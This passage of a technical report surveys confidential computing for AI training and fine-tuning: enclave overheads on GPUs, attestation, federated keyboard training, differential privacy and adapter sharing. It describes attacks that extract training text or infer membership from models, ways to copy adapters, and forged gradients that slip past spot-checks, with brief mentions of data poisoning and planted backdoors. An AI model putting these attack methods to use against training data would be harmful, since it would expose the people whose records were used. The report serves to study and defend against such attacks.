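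Asad and Grunseid trained a model of 41 billion weights on eight B200s, with each layer split across all eight. In bf16, the 16-bit number format they recommend as the default, a training step took 13% longer with encryption, 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95. The increase was 11% for a model of about 43 billion weights that divides its work among specialised parts. They attribute all of the added time to encrypted traffic between the GPUs.

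Tuning therefore helps training less than it helps inference. Bundling commands removes most of the fixed overhead, but it does not reduce the number of bytes the GPUs exchange. When the GPUs split the layers between them, a bigger batch produces more activations to send, so traffic grows along with the arithmetic. Faster arithmetic shortens the rest of the step, which makes the exchange a larger share of it.

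Asad and Grunseid use that last argument to explain why steps in FP8, an 8-bit format meant to speed up the arithmetic, took 24% longer in confidential mode. But without encryption, their FP8 steps took 14.5 seconds, slightly longer than the bf16 steps, so the argument does not fit their measurements and the extra slowdown they measured still needs an explanation.

Verma and Drean measured larger losses. The table converts Asad and Grunseid's step times into lost throughput to make the results comparable (a step that takes 13% longer reduces throughput by about 12%).

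| Measured by | GPUs | What they trained | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 × B200 | 41 billion weights, bf16 | 12% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 × B200 | 41 billion weights, FP8 | 19% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 × B200 | 43 billion weights, specialised parts | 10% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 × B300 | Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights, all weights | 21% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 × B300 | Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights, adapter only | 30% |
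| Verma and Drean | 8 × H200 | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights, all weights | 18% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 × H200 | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights, adapter only | 32% |

Encryption slows training more when only an adapter is trained, because each step does less arithmetic but needs much the same commands and coordination. The same reasoning suggests that the overhead per unit of useful work will be higher still for interactive fine-tuning and for research that copies activations out of the GPU.

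Encrypted links probably don't cause the entire loss, because the Gemma runs on H200s lost at least 18% even though NVLink between H200s is unencrypted. Verma and Drean blame commands, copies and encrypted processor memory as well as encrypted links. So training on eight Blackwell GPUs now seems to lose at least roughly 10 to 12%, even with well-tuned software. An ordinary set-up loses about twice that, and engineers could probably recover some of the difference.

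They would have to do so with fewer tools. Confidential mode disables NVIDIA's profiling of programs running on a GPU and restricts its event timers, because precise timings could leak information about protected data. Engineers can still time whole steps and trace activity on the CPU, but they would have to do detailed profiling on an unprotected machine.

### Older figures from the H100

Lee, Wang and colleagues report much higher figures for training in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (January 2025). They studied data-parallel training, in which each GPU holds a full copy of the model and works on different examples. They assumed H100 GPUs with every link between them encrypted. NVIDIA had released no driver for that setup, so they wrote their own encryption routines to run on the GPUs' ordinary cores and checked them against a real H100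 in confidential mode.

The GPUs combined their gradients by passing pieces around a ring. With n GPUs, this takes n − 1 rounds to add up the pieces and n − 1 more to distribute the totals. In each round, every GPU encrypts the piece it sends and attaches a tag that would reveal tampering, and it decrypts the piece it receives and checks that piece's tag. Lee and colleagues count this as 4(n − 1) security operations per exchange, or 4k(n − 1) for k exchanges in a step. GPT-2 XL, the largest model they tested, needed 142 exchanges per step, which with four GPUs required 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 operations. A small image model with five exchanges needed 60.

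With encryption, training steps on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL. Lee and colleagues then had the GPUs collect gradients into chunks of about 430 megabytes instead of 44, which cut the number of transfers from 145 to 9. GPT-2 XL still took 3.03 times as long as without encryption. It was an extreme case because each GPU processed only one example per step, so there was little computation relative to the encryption overhead.

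These multiples are now out of date, since Blackwell's own link encryption reduces bandwidth by at most 18%. The advice to send fewer, larger messages still holds, because small ones remain about four times slower. Data-parallel training also has more room for tuning than training with split layers. The size of its gradients depends only on the model, so a larger batch adds computation without adding communication.

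*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested a server that had to keep swapping model weights because its single H100 could serve only one of three small models at a time. Without confidential mode, latency was 20 to 30% lower and throughput 45 to 70% higher. Given a 40-second deadline, the server completed about half the requests in time with confidential mode and about 70% without it. Given 80 seconds, it completed more than 90% in both cases.

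Better software can remove much of this overhead too. Yin and Wang took 287 seconds to load a model of 120 billion weights onto a confidential B300 with vLLM's standard loader, and 8.4 seconds with a loader that prepared several secure connections in advance and copied the model over all of them at once.

### Training across many machines

None of these studies measured training across several machines, which is how developers train the largest models. Normally a network card reads a GPU's memory directly and sends the data to a card in another machine, which writes them into a GPU there. NVIDIA calls this GPUDirect RDMA. Current confidential mode blocks it, so the data have to go from the GPU through the bounce buffer into the confidential virtual machine, across the network to another virtual machine, and through a second bounce buffer to the receiving GPU. Inference services that read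 prompts on one machine and write answers on another have to send data by the same route.

As a rough calculation, suppose two eight-GPU machines train copies of Asad and Grunseid's 41-billion-weight model. At two bytes per weight, the gradients come to 82 gigabytes, or about 10 for each GPU. Each GPU's encrypted path to the processor carries about 10 gigabytes per second, so sending the gradients takes about a second, and receiving the other machine's takes another unless the two transfers overlap. That would add 6 to 13% to a 15.8-second training step, before counting network encryption and waiting.

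Encryption would slow a run much more if the steps were shorter, or if the run split individual layers across machines and so had to exchange activations many times per step. Yin and Wang measured 510 gigabytes per second between two GPUs over NVLink inside an enclave, about 45 times the speed of the path through the processor. Developers therefore have a strong reason to keep the most frequent exchanges on NVLink.

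The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) is a standard meant to shorten the detour. It would let a confidential virtual machine check a device, such as a GPU or a network card, and then admit it to the protected boundary. The device could then read the virtual machine's memory directly, while hardware encrypted the traffic on the bus. If both the GPU and the network card supported TDISP, direct transfers between them could work again inside the boundary. TDISP needs new hardware, drivers and Linux kernel support, and none of the machines in these studies had it.

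TDISP would help less with training inside one machine, because it covers the bus between the processor and its devices, but the performance losses that Asad and Grunseid found in training arose on NVLink. It also would not let the switches add up encrypted numbers.

NVIDIA is also enlarging the protected group of GPUs, so that fewer exchanges go over the network. The rack-wide environment of its Rubin platform covers 72 GPUs, compared with at most eight in the Blackwell servers that these studies used, though the largest training runs will still need many racks. According to VentureBeat, the new rack has twice the NVLink bandwidth per GPU and two and a half times the computing power of the previous one. If the fixed overheads stay the same, they will take up a larger share of each step on these faster chips, as they did when Yin and Wang moved from the RTX Pro 6000 to the B300.

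On October 21, 2026, NVIDIA announced Confidential Bare Metal for the earlier Grace Blackwell racks. It is aimed at frontier model developers who rent whole servers from a cloud provider. According to Super Protocol (2026), a company that sells confidential computing, these customers do not get a ready-made confidential virtual machine and must build and harden the host operating system and all the software above it themselves. The developer therefore controls the whole machine, but a data owner has much more code to inspect before trusting the system with training data.

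## Confidential training on proprietary data

How much code a data owner has to read depends on whose data the training run uses. A developer that trains on its own data can approve its own program. If the data come from several organisations, each has to be satisfied with the program, the machines and the plans for the finished model.

### Who distrusts whom

In the simplest arrangement, one developer rents machines to train its own model on its own data and distrusts only the cloud provider. Schambach, Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnclaveX* that, without an enclave, developers who depend on the large clouds have to share both sensitive data and training code with them. An enclave hides both from the provider. The developer can still change its program every day, because it approves each new measurement itself.

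Several data owners may instead want to pool records that they will not show each other. Hospitals have trained models on medical records this way, and banks have done so to detect fraud. Each owner distrusts the cloud provider, the developer and the other owners, who may be its competitors. The developer also has reason to distrust the owners. *VerifiableFL* (2024) gives the example of a data provider that fails to remove personal information, perhaps because of a bug, or deliberately adds prohibited data to poison the model. Bad training records affect the model that everyone in the pool receives, whereas a bad prompt affects only one answer.

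A developer may also want to hide the weights of a dangerous model from its own staff, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest. They cite *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research institute RAND, which strongly recommends confidential computing for the two highest of its five security levels. RAND asks for an enclave that withstands physical attacks, an encryption key that is created and kept inside it, and code that auditors have examined and signed in advance. The training data may not be secret in this case. But the people the enclave must keep out also write the program and run the machines. An employee who could approve a new measurement alone could approve a program that copies out the weights, so approval has to require several people or an outside auditor.

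### A training run from start to finish

A confidential training run uses the same attestation, key release and encrypted storage as an inference service, but each does a somewhat different job.

The machines first check one another. In *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026), Daly, Xiao and colleagues at Google describe a system they built in which one "root" enclave coordinates the run. The root checks the measurement of each worker enclave while setting up an encrypted channel, and it sends no work until the check passes. If workers use GPUs, the check must cover those too. Asad and Grunseid note that a GPU in confidential mode releases its session keys only after its attestation is validated. A WhatsApp user's phone checks the first enclave at the moment of use, but a hospital cannot supervise a run that lasts for weeks and may add machines along the way, so it approves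 the root's program once and relies on that program to reject any machine that fails.

Each data owner then uses key release to let the approved program decrypt that owner's uploaded records. Unlike an inference user, who decides with each prompt whether to send it, a training data owner gives standing permission for everything the program will do, including whatever it later sends out. When owners pool their data, they must all approve the same measurement, so fixing a bug during training means asking all of them again.

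Developers can avoid some of this by leaving ordinary settings out of the measured program. Google's system lets the operator supply these settings while the program runs. Auditors never see the values, but they can read how the program uses them. If the operator can choose the number of training rounds, for example, the measured code needs to set a fixed maximum.

Next, the program cleans the data, a stage that inference doesn't have. Engineers normally do this partly by eye. They read samples, notice that a column is in the wrong units and remove duplicates. Nobody can look at the data inside an enclave, so the program has to follow rules written in advance or use a model to read the data. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier Google service in which a language model inside an enclave turned raw text into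 structured summaries before the system computed any statistics.

Cleaning data inside the enclave addresses the concern raised in *VerifiableFL*, because no owner can skip a step that the shared program performs. It can also find duplicates that no owner could find alone, such as a patient who attended two hospitals. But it cannot determine whether a record is true. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) make this point about web data in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, where a trusted computer that fetches the data can show which source it came from, but not that the source is right. Error messages also need care, because one that quotes a faulty record would reveal it.

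During training, the GPUs exchange gradients, encrypted and tagged against tampering as Lee and colleagues describe. The tags are at least as important as the encryption, because a tampered gradient changes the weights, and every later step builds on them. Engineers also expect to follow the error and read sample outputs so that they can stop a run if it goes wrong. Because these depend on the secret records, the owners have to decide in advance which may leave the enclave, and how often.

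The program also has to save its progress in files called checkpoints. Google's root enclave signs each checkpoint and encrypts it under a key that the key service gives only to the same program. A host that cannot read a checkpoint could still restart the program from an old one. If the program releases results with random noise added to hide individual records, an operator could restart it 100 times from the same checkpoint and average the 100 results, each with different noise, to cut the noise to a tenth.

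Google's key service prevents this by keeping a record of the latest release. The root enclave can release a result only by updating that record in the same operation. Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that trains for 1,000 rounds, saves a checkpoint after every round and releases a model after every tenth. If the root enclave fails during round 206, its replacement may start from any checkpoint from rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one, because it would then release the round 200 model a second time. An inference server that keeps no conversations has no comparable state to protect. If it fails, the user's device sends the request again.

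The replacement machine must pass the same checks as the original before it gets any keys. Newer software may be released during a long run. At the weekly pace of Meta's base images, several releases would come out during a three-week run. If a replacement has to run patched software, its measurement will be different, and the data owners must have approved the new measurement or agreed on who may approve it for them.

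Finally, the program might release the weights to the developer or to every member of the pool. If the aim is to hide them from staff, it instead encrypts them under a key that only an approved inference enclave can obtain.

### Federated training of a phone keyboard

Google introduced federated learning in 2016 to train models on data that stay with their owners. In the original method, each phone computes a gradient from its own records and sends only the gradient to a server, which combines gradients from many phones. The model has to be small enough for a phone to train, and each round of training depends on which phones are charging and connected to Wi-Fi. Phone owners also could not check what the server did.

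Daly and colleagues describe the replacement that now trains language models for Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android. Phones upload the training records themselves, encrypted, and enclaves on Google's servers do the training. The system is called federated although the data leave the phone. Google's researchers had already proposed in 2024 to define the term by the owner's control over the data and the programs that may use them, rather than by where the computation takes place.

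That control rests on an access policy, which contains the full text of the Python training program and the hashes of the software that the root and worker enclaves run. Before uploading anything, the phone checks that the policy and the key service's software appear in a public log. It then encrypts its records and binds them to the policy. The key service releases the decryption key only to enclaves that the policy lists. Publishing the policy also makes the training program public.

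Google runs the key service in a group of enclaves too, so outsiders can inspect its software rather than just trust its operator. The keys also expire, so if they last 30 days and the phones take six days to upload, the program has 24 days to produce results, although the service enforces the deadline only on a best-effort basis.

For a Japanese language model, the old system trained for 38 days and used data from 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point. Another 6.5 million received work but never finished it, and 20.5 million never received any. The enclave system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all, so phones that are rarely available have a better chance of influencing the model.

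So far, the system's largest models have 10 million weights. Daly and colleagues expect that much larger ones would need GPUs in the worker enclaves and faster communication between the workers and the root. A federated agriculture project described in *Private Computation Space* (2026) also uses confidential virtual machines, because joint cryptographic computation would need much more computing power.

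### What finished weights reveal

Unlike an ordinary inference service, a training run produces a model from data that the model's recipients were not allowed to see. Even if the enclave works perfectly and every signature is valid, the recipients may be able to recover training records from the model. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) raises a similar problem for models that process sensitive documents, whose outputs can leak the inputs even when the models run in an enclave.

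One of the two main ways researchers measure the leak is extraction, which means getting a model to reproduce training text. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, showed that a careless test exaggerates the leak, because a good model can correctly predict a short continuation that wasn't in its training data. They gave OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion weights, 50 tokens of a Wikipedia entry and checked whether it continued with exactly the next ten. It did so for 7.5% of entries from its training data, but also for 1.8% of entries written after its training ended. When they checked the next 50 tokens instead, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%.

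They applied the same comparison to whole books with Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 70 billion weights. For each book in the training data, they chose a newer book by the same author and counted a passage as memorised only if the model gave it a higher probability than any passage in the newer book. By this test the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and almost nothing of a less famous book. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code*, however, lay in passages that someone could get the model to produce word for word, with 95% probability, in 100,000 attempts. But a person who holds the weights can compute the probability of any text they suspect was in the data, without needing the model to produce it.

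Keeping the weights in an enclave and selling only answers prevents that test but not extraction. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave commercial models the opening of a book and simply asked them to continue it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* nearly word for word, and xAI's Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. The models date from 2025, and most of the experiments, which covered eleven copyrighted books, recovered no more than 10%. Popular books also appear many times in training data, through copies and quotations, whereas a hospital record may appear only once.

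Membership inference, the other main measure, tests whether a particular record was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive, for example if the data came from an addiction clinic. Researchers often score these attacks by AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training data, which is 0.5 for guessing.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) repeated an official training stage of a one-billion-weight OLMo 2 model, using 7,814 pairs of similar documents and a coin toss to decide which document in each pair to include. The original model, trained on the same data apart from the substitutions, gave a near-perfect comparison that no real attacker would have. An attack that used this comparison to identify training documents scored 0.767 on documents the model had seen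 once. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of outside documents, however, it identified only 3.8% of the training documents. A refined score with a separate threshold for each kind of document raised this to 31.4%. Attacks with no model to compare against scored within 0.07 of guessing.

The results depend heavily on repetition. When Banaei and colleagues inserted scientific papers several times, the attack identified most of them after between four and eight exposures. Groups of documents are also much easier to detect than single ones. With a good comparison model, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that a collection had been used, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If hospitals pooled their data, a rival might therefore learn that a certain hospital took part even if it could not identify any patient.

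Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, likewise found that strong attacks work on pretrained models but score below 0.7 in practical settings. Models fine-tuned on small datasets leak more because training repeats the same records many times. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average score of 0.826 and, on one dataset, 19.8% of members identified at a 1% false-alarm rate. For a model that controls a robot, *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that the score rose from 0.50 to 0.91 within 3,000 training steps. Stopping early would have reduced the leak but made the robot worse at its tasks.

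*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that a low average membership score can hide leaks concentrated in individual records. Testing can find such leaks but cannot rule them out, and an attacker may later have a better method.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits in advance how much any one record can affect the result, whatever method an attacker uses. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by the addition or removal of a single record. Let M be a training procedure that involves chance, and let S be any set of possible finished models. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

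Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In words, including a person's record can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ. The smaller ε is, the less the finished model can reveal about whether the record was included. The guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows every other record. This is useful when hospitals pool their data, because each hospital knows its own patients' records.

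ε is easy to misread because it is an exponent. The factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 2,981 at ε = 8. The table shows the consequences for membership inference, leaving out the tiny effect of δ. The last column assumes the attacker starts with even odds on whether the record was in the data.

| ε | Factor e^ε | Highest share of training records identified, at 1% false alarms | Highest confidence starting from 50% |
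|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% | 88% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

At ε = 8, the formula allows an attacker to be almost certain. Known attacks fall far short of these limits. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on small models trained at ε = 4, where the factor is about 55. One attack scored 0.52 on one dataset and 0.50 on another, compared with 0.62 on models trained without protection. A large ε may still be useful, but its protection then depends on current attacks being weak, which the mathematics does not guarantee.

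The definition of a record matters as much as ε. If a person has k records and the guarantee covers one, the limit on privacy loss for all of them together is k times ε. Hospitals that pool their data therefore have to decide whether to protect each scan, each patient or each hospital. A guarantee for each patient would still let the model learn and reveal that one hospital's patients have an unusual disease.

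The usual way to train with this guarantee is DP-SGD, a modified form of ordinary training. Each step goes as follows.

1. The program picks a batch of B examples at random.
2. It computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each example. Ordinary training needs only their sum.
3. It clips each gradient to a maximum length C, by multiplying it by the smaller of 1 and C / ‖gᵢ‖. A gradient three times too long shrinks to a third, and a short one stays as it is.
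4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every number in the total. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σC, where σ is the noise multiplier.
5. It divides the total by B and uses the result to update the weights as usual.

After clipping, one record can change the total by at most C, and the noise is large enough to obscure a change of that size. Each step reveals a little more about the data, so the program tracks the total privacy loss and stops when it reaches the agreed ε. Choosing each batch at random reduces the privacy loss per step, because an attacker does not know whether a given record was in the batch.

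Larger batches help because dividing by B shrinks the noise but leaves the average gradient about as large. This is why private training at scale needs so much computing power. *VaultGemma* (2025), by Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues at Google, describes an open model with a billion weights trained from the start with DP-SGD. Each step used about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's own chips. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

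Training this way lowered VaultGemma's quality. On HellaSwag, a test of picking the sensible ending to a short description, it scored 39.1, against 61.0 for the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. On TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, it scored 11.2 against 39.8. It is roughly level with GPT-2, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights, which scored 47.9 and 6.0. Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe, so privacy may not account for the whole gap. The steep loss on TriviaQA is unsurprising, though, because limiting the effect of any single passage makes it hard to learn facts that few passages mention.

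Google's team tested about a million training samples and found no memorised text in the differentially private model, while every ordinary Gemma model had memorised some. However, the guarantee covers one sequence, and Google's data mixture could include the same document up to seven times. For a short document with seven copies, the limit would rise from ε = 2 to ε = 14, which would let the document change the probability of an outcome by a factor of more than a million. The guarantee is also weaker for long documents spread over several sequences.

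Differential privacy reduced quality less in Google's keyboard models, though their task is much smaller. Google measures their privacy in zCDP, a related quantity, which it cut from 0.641 to 0.215 for an English model. This lowers ε from about 8.3 to about 4.7 under the standard conversion, with δ at one in ten billion. In a trial with 3.5 million devices in each group, people typed as fast as before and corrected the keyboard's suggestions about as often. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

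The enclave made part of this improvement possible. Because the program has all the uploads before it starts, it can spread each phone's contributions evenly. Over 5,000 rounds, each phone took part at most three times, compared with up to eight in the old system, so the program needed much less noise for the same level of privacy. The privacy calculation still cannot include the benefit of choosing phones at random, because Google's operators can see which encrypted uploads the program opens in each round.

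### Proving that the noise was added

Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure, and a finished model does not show which procedure produced it. Anyone who downloads VaultGemma therefore has to trust Google's account of the training. Companies have a motive to cheat, since the noise that differential privacy requires makes their models worse, and they can also make mistakes. Ge and colleagues mention an audit that found one component of Apple's differential privacy system running with the protection turned off.

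An enclave can supply the missing evidence if the whole of DP-SGD runs inside it. The measured program contains the clipping, the noise and the accounting, so an outsider can read it and check the attestation. Google's keyboard system does this. Google's published sample policy includes a fixed ceiling on the privacy budget, which the program enforces whatever settings the operator supplies. The enclave has to generate the noise and keep it there, because an operator who knew the noise could subtract it.

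Many data centres have GPUs with no confidential mode, or with one that works poorly across several GPUs. Ge and colleagues designed a way to certify DP-SGD on such hardware. They keep the model, the source of randomness and the checking in an enclave on the CPU, and run the heavy arithmetic on an ordinary GPU that the company controls.

In each step, the GPU computes and clips the gradients and sends their average to the enclave. After receiving the average, the enclave secretly chooses with probability p to check the step by repeating the calculation. It also releases the seed from which both sides generate that step's noise. It doesn't release the seed earlier because a GPU that already had the noise could send a gradient that cancels it. If a check fails, the enclave refuses to issue a certificate.

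If the enclave checks each step with probability p, a company that cheats in m steps escapes every check with probability (1 − p)^m. With p = 0.1, it would get away with 50 false steps only about once in 200 attempts. The enclave cannot require its results to match the GPU's exactly, because a GPU and a CPU round numbers differently. It has to allow some tolerance, and a dishonest company could hide small changes within it. The enclave therefore adds up the differences it finds and stops the run if the total gets too large.

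In small tests, Ge and colleagues trained adapters for GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two older language models with at most a few hundred million weights, on a single recent GPU that they treated as untrusted. Checking one step in ten added between 4.4% and 14.9% to training time on language tasks. Running all the training in the processor's enclave would have taken eight to nine times as long. Each check would take more computation on a larger model, and checking already delayed training on the largest one they tried.

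The certificate is also weaker against a few false steps than against many. Ge and colleagues tried to obtain a better model undetected by forging gradients in 50 steps. This improved results by less than one percentage point on all but one task, where the gain was 2.3 points. They found no extra leakage with membership attacks, and conclude that a company seeking a better model has little reason to forge gradients this way.

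A company that wanted to expose one particular person could do much more damage. For a dataset of N records and T steps, of which m are false, their worst-case formula is

ε′ / ε ≈ √(1 + (m / T) × (4N² − 1))

where ε′ is the true privacy loss and ε the certified one. With 1,000 records and 10,000 steps, a single false step would multiply ε by about 20, and it would escape the checks nine times out of ten. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the factor can reach the hundreds, but regard such an attack as irrational for a company that cares about quality. That is reasonable for a careless or greedy company. It does not help a patient whom someone inside the company wants to identify.

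The design also does not hide the training data from the company, because the GPU holds the data unencrypted. The company could train a second model on the data without noise and use it privately, since the certificate covers only the model that came out of the enclave. The method suits a regulator who wants assurance about a published model, but data owners who want to keep their records from the company need the GPUs inside the enclave as well.

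## Confidential fine-tuning

Unlike training a new model on hospitals' pooled records, fine-tuning starts from a finished model, which may be a secret worth more than the data. For example, a bank may want to adapt an AI company's secret model to its own fraud reports, when the bank won't share the reports and the company won't share the weights. An enclave can fine-tune the model on the reports using ordinary key release, if both parties approve the same program and each then releases its own key.

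Both parties, however, contributed to the adapted model. The bank can argue that its reports made the model useful, and the AI company can argue that nearly all of the model existed beforehand. Attestation shows which program ran, but it does not determine who may take the result away. The parties have to agree on this before launch and write the rule into the program.

In commercial fine-tuning, the model owner usually controls the weights, the data and the training. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's service as an example. Customers upload their data and can use the tuned model only through OpenAI's interface. The company can therefore read the data and keep the weights, and customers cannot check that it did the training they paid for. A dishonest provider could skimp on the training, introduce a bias or plant a backdoor.

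### Adapters

The training method affects how cleanly the parties can divide the result. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, which mixes the data's influence with the original model. An adapter keeps them separate by storing everything learned from the data in its own small file.

The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Let W be one of the base model's weight matrices. LoRA trains two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product to W:

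W′ = W + BA

If W is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where r, called the rank, is small. For example, an 8,192 × 8,192 W contains 67,108,864 numbers. At rank 16, B and A each contain 8,192 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, or 262,144 together, which is 0.4% of the size of W.

The program multiplies an input x by A, which gives 16 numbers, multiplies those by B, and adds the result to Wx, so it never has to compute the full product BA. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves like the base model when training begins. The adapter's small size also saves memory. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that adapting all the weights of a seven-billion-weight Llama model takes 60 gigabytes of GPU memory, while training an adapter takes 16.

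Engineers can also merge the adapter by computing W + BA once and storing the sum. A model owner with a secret base model should not hand out merged weights, because each recipient would have a working copy of the model. Several recipients together could learn more, since each merged matrix differs from W only by a low-rank term. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024) presents a way to recover W from several models that share it.

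### Who gets the result

The parties can send the adapter to the data owner, leave it with the model owner, or keep it encrypted so that only an approved inference enclave can use it.

| Where the adapter goes | Who can use it | Main remaining exposure |
|---|---|---|
| To the data owner | The data owner, wherever the base model runs | Anyone who later obtains the file can test it for training records |
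| To the model owner | The model owner, and customers it admits | The model owner can run the same tests, and the data owner may be able to copy the adapter |
| Into an inference enclave | Whoever the approved program admits | Users can still learn from the answers |

Giving the adapter to the data owner, who already has the records, reveals the least about the data. If the base model is open, the data owner can run the fine-tuned model independently. If the base model is secret, the adapter is useless without the model owner's service. The adapter also reveals a little about the secret model, since the dimensions of A and B show how wide the adapted layers are.

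The training data is at risk again once the adapter file goes to anyone else. Membership inference, which tests whether a record was in the training data, works much better with a comparison model. Attackers on a large pretrained model usually lack one, but attackers on an adapter can use its base model. Ran and colleagues compared how well the adapted model and the base model predicted each record. With Llama 2 they reached an AUC of 0.775 on medical questions, 0.765 on news and 0.721 on conversations, although they had chosen cautious training settings to avoid overfitting. Among the defences they tested, dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and leaving some layers unadapted each reduced the leak without much harm to the model. Differential privacy did not both reduce the leak and preserve the model's performance.

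If the model owner keeps the adapter, it can run these tests itself, so the enclave protects the records only until training ends. The customer may also be able to copy an adapter that is meant to be hidden from it. *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied cryptographic methods that hide a customer's data from the model owner and the adapter from the customer. Some of these methods show the customer intermediate results for its own examples. Xie and colleagues took the activations from a single batch of 32 examples and adjusted a new adapter until it produced the same numbers. On one task, the copy gave the same answer as the original on 99.2% of test inputs. A copy made using only the logits, the model's raw scores for each possible answer, matched the original on about 94%.

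Part of that agreement comes from the customer's data rather than the attack. On three of the four tasks, a model that the customer trained only on its own examples agreed with the original on up to 92.2% of inputs, so copying from logits added little. On the hardest task, the copies agreed on 82.9 to 93.0% of inputs, compared with at most 72.4% for the customer's own model. The customer also needed the base model, which was public, to fit a copy this way. VeilTune avoids the leak by doing the whole training step on secret shares, random-looking pieces of the numbers that neither party can read alone. An enclave also avoids it, with less overhead, by keeping the intermediate results inside, provided the program does not show them to the data owner as a progress report.

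Customers who leave the adapter with the model owner still have to trust that the owner trained it properly. Jin and colleagues propose random checks in a processor's enclave, much as Ge and colleagues do for differential privacy. The owner divides the training into blocks of a few layers and a few steps, stores the activations, gradients and weights at the edges of each block, and sends the customer their hashes. The customer then picks which blocks the enclave will recompute. The customer learns whether the checks passed without seeing the weights, and the enclave never has to hold the whole model. As in Ge and colleagues' design, the owner still reads all the training data.

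Keeping the adapter sealed treats the two parties most equally. Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, built the inference half of such a system, for a secret adapter on a public base model. The adapter's owner releases the key to the adapter, and the user sends the prompt, only after each has checked the enclave's attestation. The enclave also checks the adapter's exact bytes as it loads them, because a genuine program could otherwise load a substitute. In 400 test dialogues, the protected service produced the same tokens as an ordinary program in the same virtual machine and took about 1% longer. Everything ran on the CPU. The cloud's TDX platform reported an out-of-date status, so Li and colleagues had to relax their own policy to use it.

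Neither party can take a sealed adapter elsewhere, and neither can use it for a new purpose without the other's approval of the new program. But users still receive answers, which can be used to copy the model (an attack Li and colleagues exclude) and also give hints about the data. Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, trained 36 adapters for one small model on data from five domains, such as medicine and computer code. The adapted models answered 200 neutral prompts such as "Describe your morning routine." From the answers alone, a classifier identified the right domain for 64% of the adapters, compared with 20% for guessing, even though its training included no other adapter from the same dataset. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere between about 40 and 86%. The domain reveals far less than a record would, but a company quietly entering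 a new business may not want rivals to learn even that.

### Fixed jobs and interactive work

All three outcomes are easiest to enforce if fine-tuning is a fixed job. Oasis' *Verifiable AI* demonstrates this with an enclave that receives the training code, checks it against a known hash and runs it. The enclave then signs a manifest, a short record of the adapter, the base model and the training data. NVIDIA FLARE's *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing* describes a similarly closed machine for training models across several organisations. Nobody can log in, and the machine gets the keys to its disks only through key release.

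Some systems lock the training settings as well as the code. Phala's *Private Training*, a product page from the company where Yin and Wang work, describes a system in which each data owner's encryption key depends on a hash of the training script and the hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. If an engineer changes the learning rate, the hash changes and the new program cannot decrypt the records owners have already uploaded.

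Engineers rarely get fine-tuning right on the first attempt. They try different batch sizes and watch the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. If the loss keeps falling on the training data but rises on held-out test data, the model is memorising, and they stop or change the settings. When the loss jumps, they look at the records that caused it and may find garbled text or answers in the wrong column. A fixed program can do part of this, for instance by trying ten learning rates and keeping the best, but nobody can write a rule in advance for every fault in data they have not seen.

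Attestation describes the software at launch, so it cannot cover what these engineers do afterwards. If that software includes a Python interpreter that accepts commands, the measurement is the same whether an engineer then types a command that prints the loss or one that uploads every record. Hashing each command as it arrived would record the theft but not prevent it, because the data owner would already have released the key.

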